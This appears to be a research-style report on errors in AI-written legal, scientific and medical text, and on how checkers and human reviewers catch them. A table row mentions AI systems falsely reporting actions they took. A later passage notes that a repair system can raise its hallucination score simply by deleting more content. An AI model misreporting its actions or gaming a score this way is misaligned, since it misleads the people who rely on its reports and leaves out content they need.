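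Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and thinks the number of cases is small, all things considered. Nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written text, so the count can't be turned into an error rate. The count also includes only the errors that somebody notices. An invented case is easy to expose because the opposing lawyer searches for it and finds nothing. A subtly wrong description of a real case can go unnoticed, so a shift from invented cases to wrong descriptions would lower the count even if the total number of errors stayed the same.

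Fabricated references in scientific papers became more common up to 2025. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 references to works that do not exist. Preprint moderators and journal reviewers caught only a fraction of them. Checking whether a work exists is among the simplest checks available, so these errors probably survived because nobody checked.

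### Which errors survive

Where the basic checks do run, the errors that remain tend to be ones those checks were never designed to find.

| Surviving error | Why it gets through | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| A real source cited for something it does not say | A lookup confirms that the source exists | A judge model or a person who reads the whole source |
| An omission | A claim checker examines only what the answer contains | A list of required content, or a comparison that starts from the source and looks for each item in the answer |
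| A wrong inference from true facts | No source states the conclusion, so there is no passage to compare it with | A program that repeats the calculation, or an expert |
| A false premise from the user | The answer agrees with its input | A check of the question against outside records before the model answers |
| A false report of an action | No document covers the action | A comparison with the record of tool calls |

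The free Citation Lookup tool that Hicks describes is the simplest kind of check. Its developer version compares every citation in a brief with a collection of more than 18 million and flags those it can't find. A separate tool, a citator, shows whether a later court has overturned the case. Hicks leaves it to a careful reader to decide whether the case supports the argument, though judge models like those Demir and Canbaz tested could help.

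People can leave this error in place even after someone points it out. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a case in Delaware's business court, the defendants complained that a brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The lawyer admitted using AI without verifying the citations and filed a corrected version. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The new version would have passed a check for false quotations. Social Science Space reports that fabricated citations were the most common type of error in court cases up to December 2025, but that misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent.

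Omissions can outnumber hallucinations. Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, put 2,075 mental health questions to the model Llama 3.3. GPT-4o wrote the questions from combinations of user, topic, situation and tone. Three people labelled each answer, and experts settled disagreements. Of the answers, 6.5% contained a hallucination and 13.2% left out important guidance. Omissions outnumbered hallucinations by about the same ratio in Asgari and colleagues' clinical notes.

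An output check can itself cause omissions. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared ways to repair 916 answers that a detector had flagged. Deleting the flagged claims reduced hallucination most, while rewriting them with a model kept the most content but left more errors. This ranking held across three families of judge models, though the size of the differences varied considerably. According to the paper, a repair system can always improve its hallucination score by deleting more. The study did not test whether the shorter answers served readers better.

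Wrong inferences are harder to check, but a program can catch some of them. For example, a chart may give a patient's weight as 80 kg and the prescribed dose as 5 mg per kg, while a summary gives the dose as 500 mg. The chart doesn't state the total dose, but a program can multiply the two numbers and get 400 mg. This is much easier if the model records which figures it used than if the program has to work them out from the finished text. No such program exists for a conclusion like "the rash was caused by the antibiotic", which depends on timing, other possible causes and medical judgement.

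Even a perfect check that an answer matches its source can miss errors caused by a false premise in the prompt. In a 2025 study at Mount Sinai, researchers wrote 300 patient cases, each with one invented detail, such as a nonexistent laboratory test or medical condition. Respan's *Clinical AI Hallucination* (2026) reports that six models repeated or elaborated on the detail in 65.9% of answers on average, and that a one-line warning in the prompt reduced this to 44.2%. A checker that uses the case description as its source would rate these answers as well supported.

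Confident wording makes the problem worse. HIT Consultant (2026) quotes Eyal Klang of Mount Sinai, who says that for these models the way a claim is written matters more than whether it is correct. A polished discharge summary with one error is therefore a dangerous input, especially if another model wrote it. Checking the summary against a medical database can catch a condition that does not exist, but not a plausible but wrong blood result, which only the laboratory's own record can correct.

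### Errors that matter more than others

All the rates so far weight every error equally. A wrong year in a drug's history counts as much as a wrong dose, so a remedy that removes many trivial errors looks better than one that removes a few dangerous ones.

Suppose system A leaves 12 wrong claims in every 1,000, all about harmless dates, while system B leaves four, three of them harmless and one a dangerous dose. If a clinician rates the harmless errors at 1 each and the dose at 100, the total harm is 12 for A and 103 for B. B makes a third as many errors but does almost nine times as much harm. Real errors also vary in severity. In Asgari and colleagues' study, 44% of the hallucinations could have affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

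In February 2026, Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposed a score for medical advice that takes account of risk. A program searches each reply for phrases such as instructions to stop a drug, changes of dose, warnings of urgency and names of high-risk medicines. Each phrase has a weight w that Doshi set by hand, and n is 1 if the phrase appears in the reply and 0 if it does not:

risk score = (sum of w · n over all phrases) / (1 + log(1 + length of the reply)).

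The division keeps replies from scoring high just because they are long. Suppose "stop taking" has a weight of 3. A 99-token reply that wrongly tells a patient to stop taking a blood thinner scores 3 / (1 + ln 100) = 0.54. A reply of the same length that invents a story about the drug's discovery scores zero. An ordinary count would record one hallucination in each reply.

The score does not test whether the advice is correct, a serious limitation that Doshi acknowledges. For a patient with chest tightness and shortness of breath, "go to the emergency room" is probably good advice, yet it raises the score, while a reply that omits the emergency room may score zero. Choosing replies by this score alone would favor the more dangerous one. Doshi tested the score on 200 invented questions with three small models from the FLAN-T5 family, and later on Phi-3-mini, all far behind current models.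 The largest FLAN-T5 model gave treatment instructions in 31.0% of its replies and the middle one in 2.5%, but without a test of correctness this shows only which model was more likely to give instructions.

The paper is therefore useful as an argument for weighting errors by harm, but not as a measure of current systems. For a better score, reviewers would first establish that a statement is wrong or missing, and clinicians would then rate the likely harm. The score has to include omissions, because ranking by hallucination alone would have put some of the most dangerous answers in Ni and colleagues' study among the safest. Llama 3.3 hallucinated in only 4.3% of answers about crisis and suicide, compared with 10.9% of those about medication, but it left out important guidance in 36.2% of the crisis answers, by far the highest share of any topic.

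Weighting errors by harm also affects which claims most need human review. A hospital could send every claim about a dose or an allergy to a pharmacist, even if the checker approved it, and rely on the checker for everything else. This would leave the overall hallucination rate almost unchanged while removing much of the expected harm.

### Do human reviewers catch the rest?

Most companies that sell these systems leave the final check to a person. NYU Langone Health tested this with 100 hospital admissions. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of those written by physicians. But senior physicians who reviewed the notes flagged more inaccuracies in the ones that began as AI drafts. The hospital is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to trust polished computer-generated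 text and overlook its mistakes.

The pilot was small, and the junior doctors may also have edited less because the AI drafts were better written. Still, the drafts with more errors received less correction, when a final check should correct them more. The senior physicians' success suggests that a second reader who did not prepare the note can recover some of the loss, though their time is more expensive.

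Doctors vary in how much they trust these tools. In the seven-hospital study of Epic's tool, 97.8% of the clinicians surveyed found it easy to use, but only 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little verification. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes separate feedback on 208 summaries from a similar tool. Physicians marked 75 as negative, and their complaints included missing information and errors. Such feedback shows that physicians notice some errors, but it doesn't show what share they notice.

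Omissions are probably the hardest errors for a reviewer to catch. A doctor can check a stated dose against the chart in a minute, but can only discover a missing allergy by reading the notes that the summary was meant to replace. Links from each sentence to its source make the dose faster to check but don't help the doctor find the missing allergy.

Remedies that make errors rarer may also make reviewers less watchful. The clearest evidence comes from visual search. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in simulated baggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the scans contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading a medical summary is a different task, and testing for the same effect there would require varying the number of planted errors while keeping the summaries otherwise alike. But errors become similarly rare for the reviewer, who would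 meet one wrong claim in 83 at an error rate of 1.2%, compared with one in ten at 10%.

Errors could become much more likely if a reviewer's attention slips. If 1.2% of claims are still wrong after retrieval and a checker, and the reviewer catches 80% of those, 0.24% of all claims are still wrong, and a report of 50 claims has an 11% chance of containing an error. If the reviewer catches only 40%, the chance rises to 30%.
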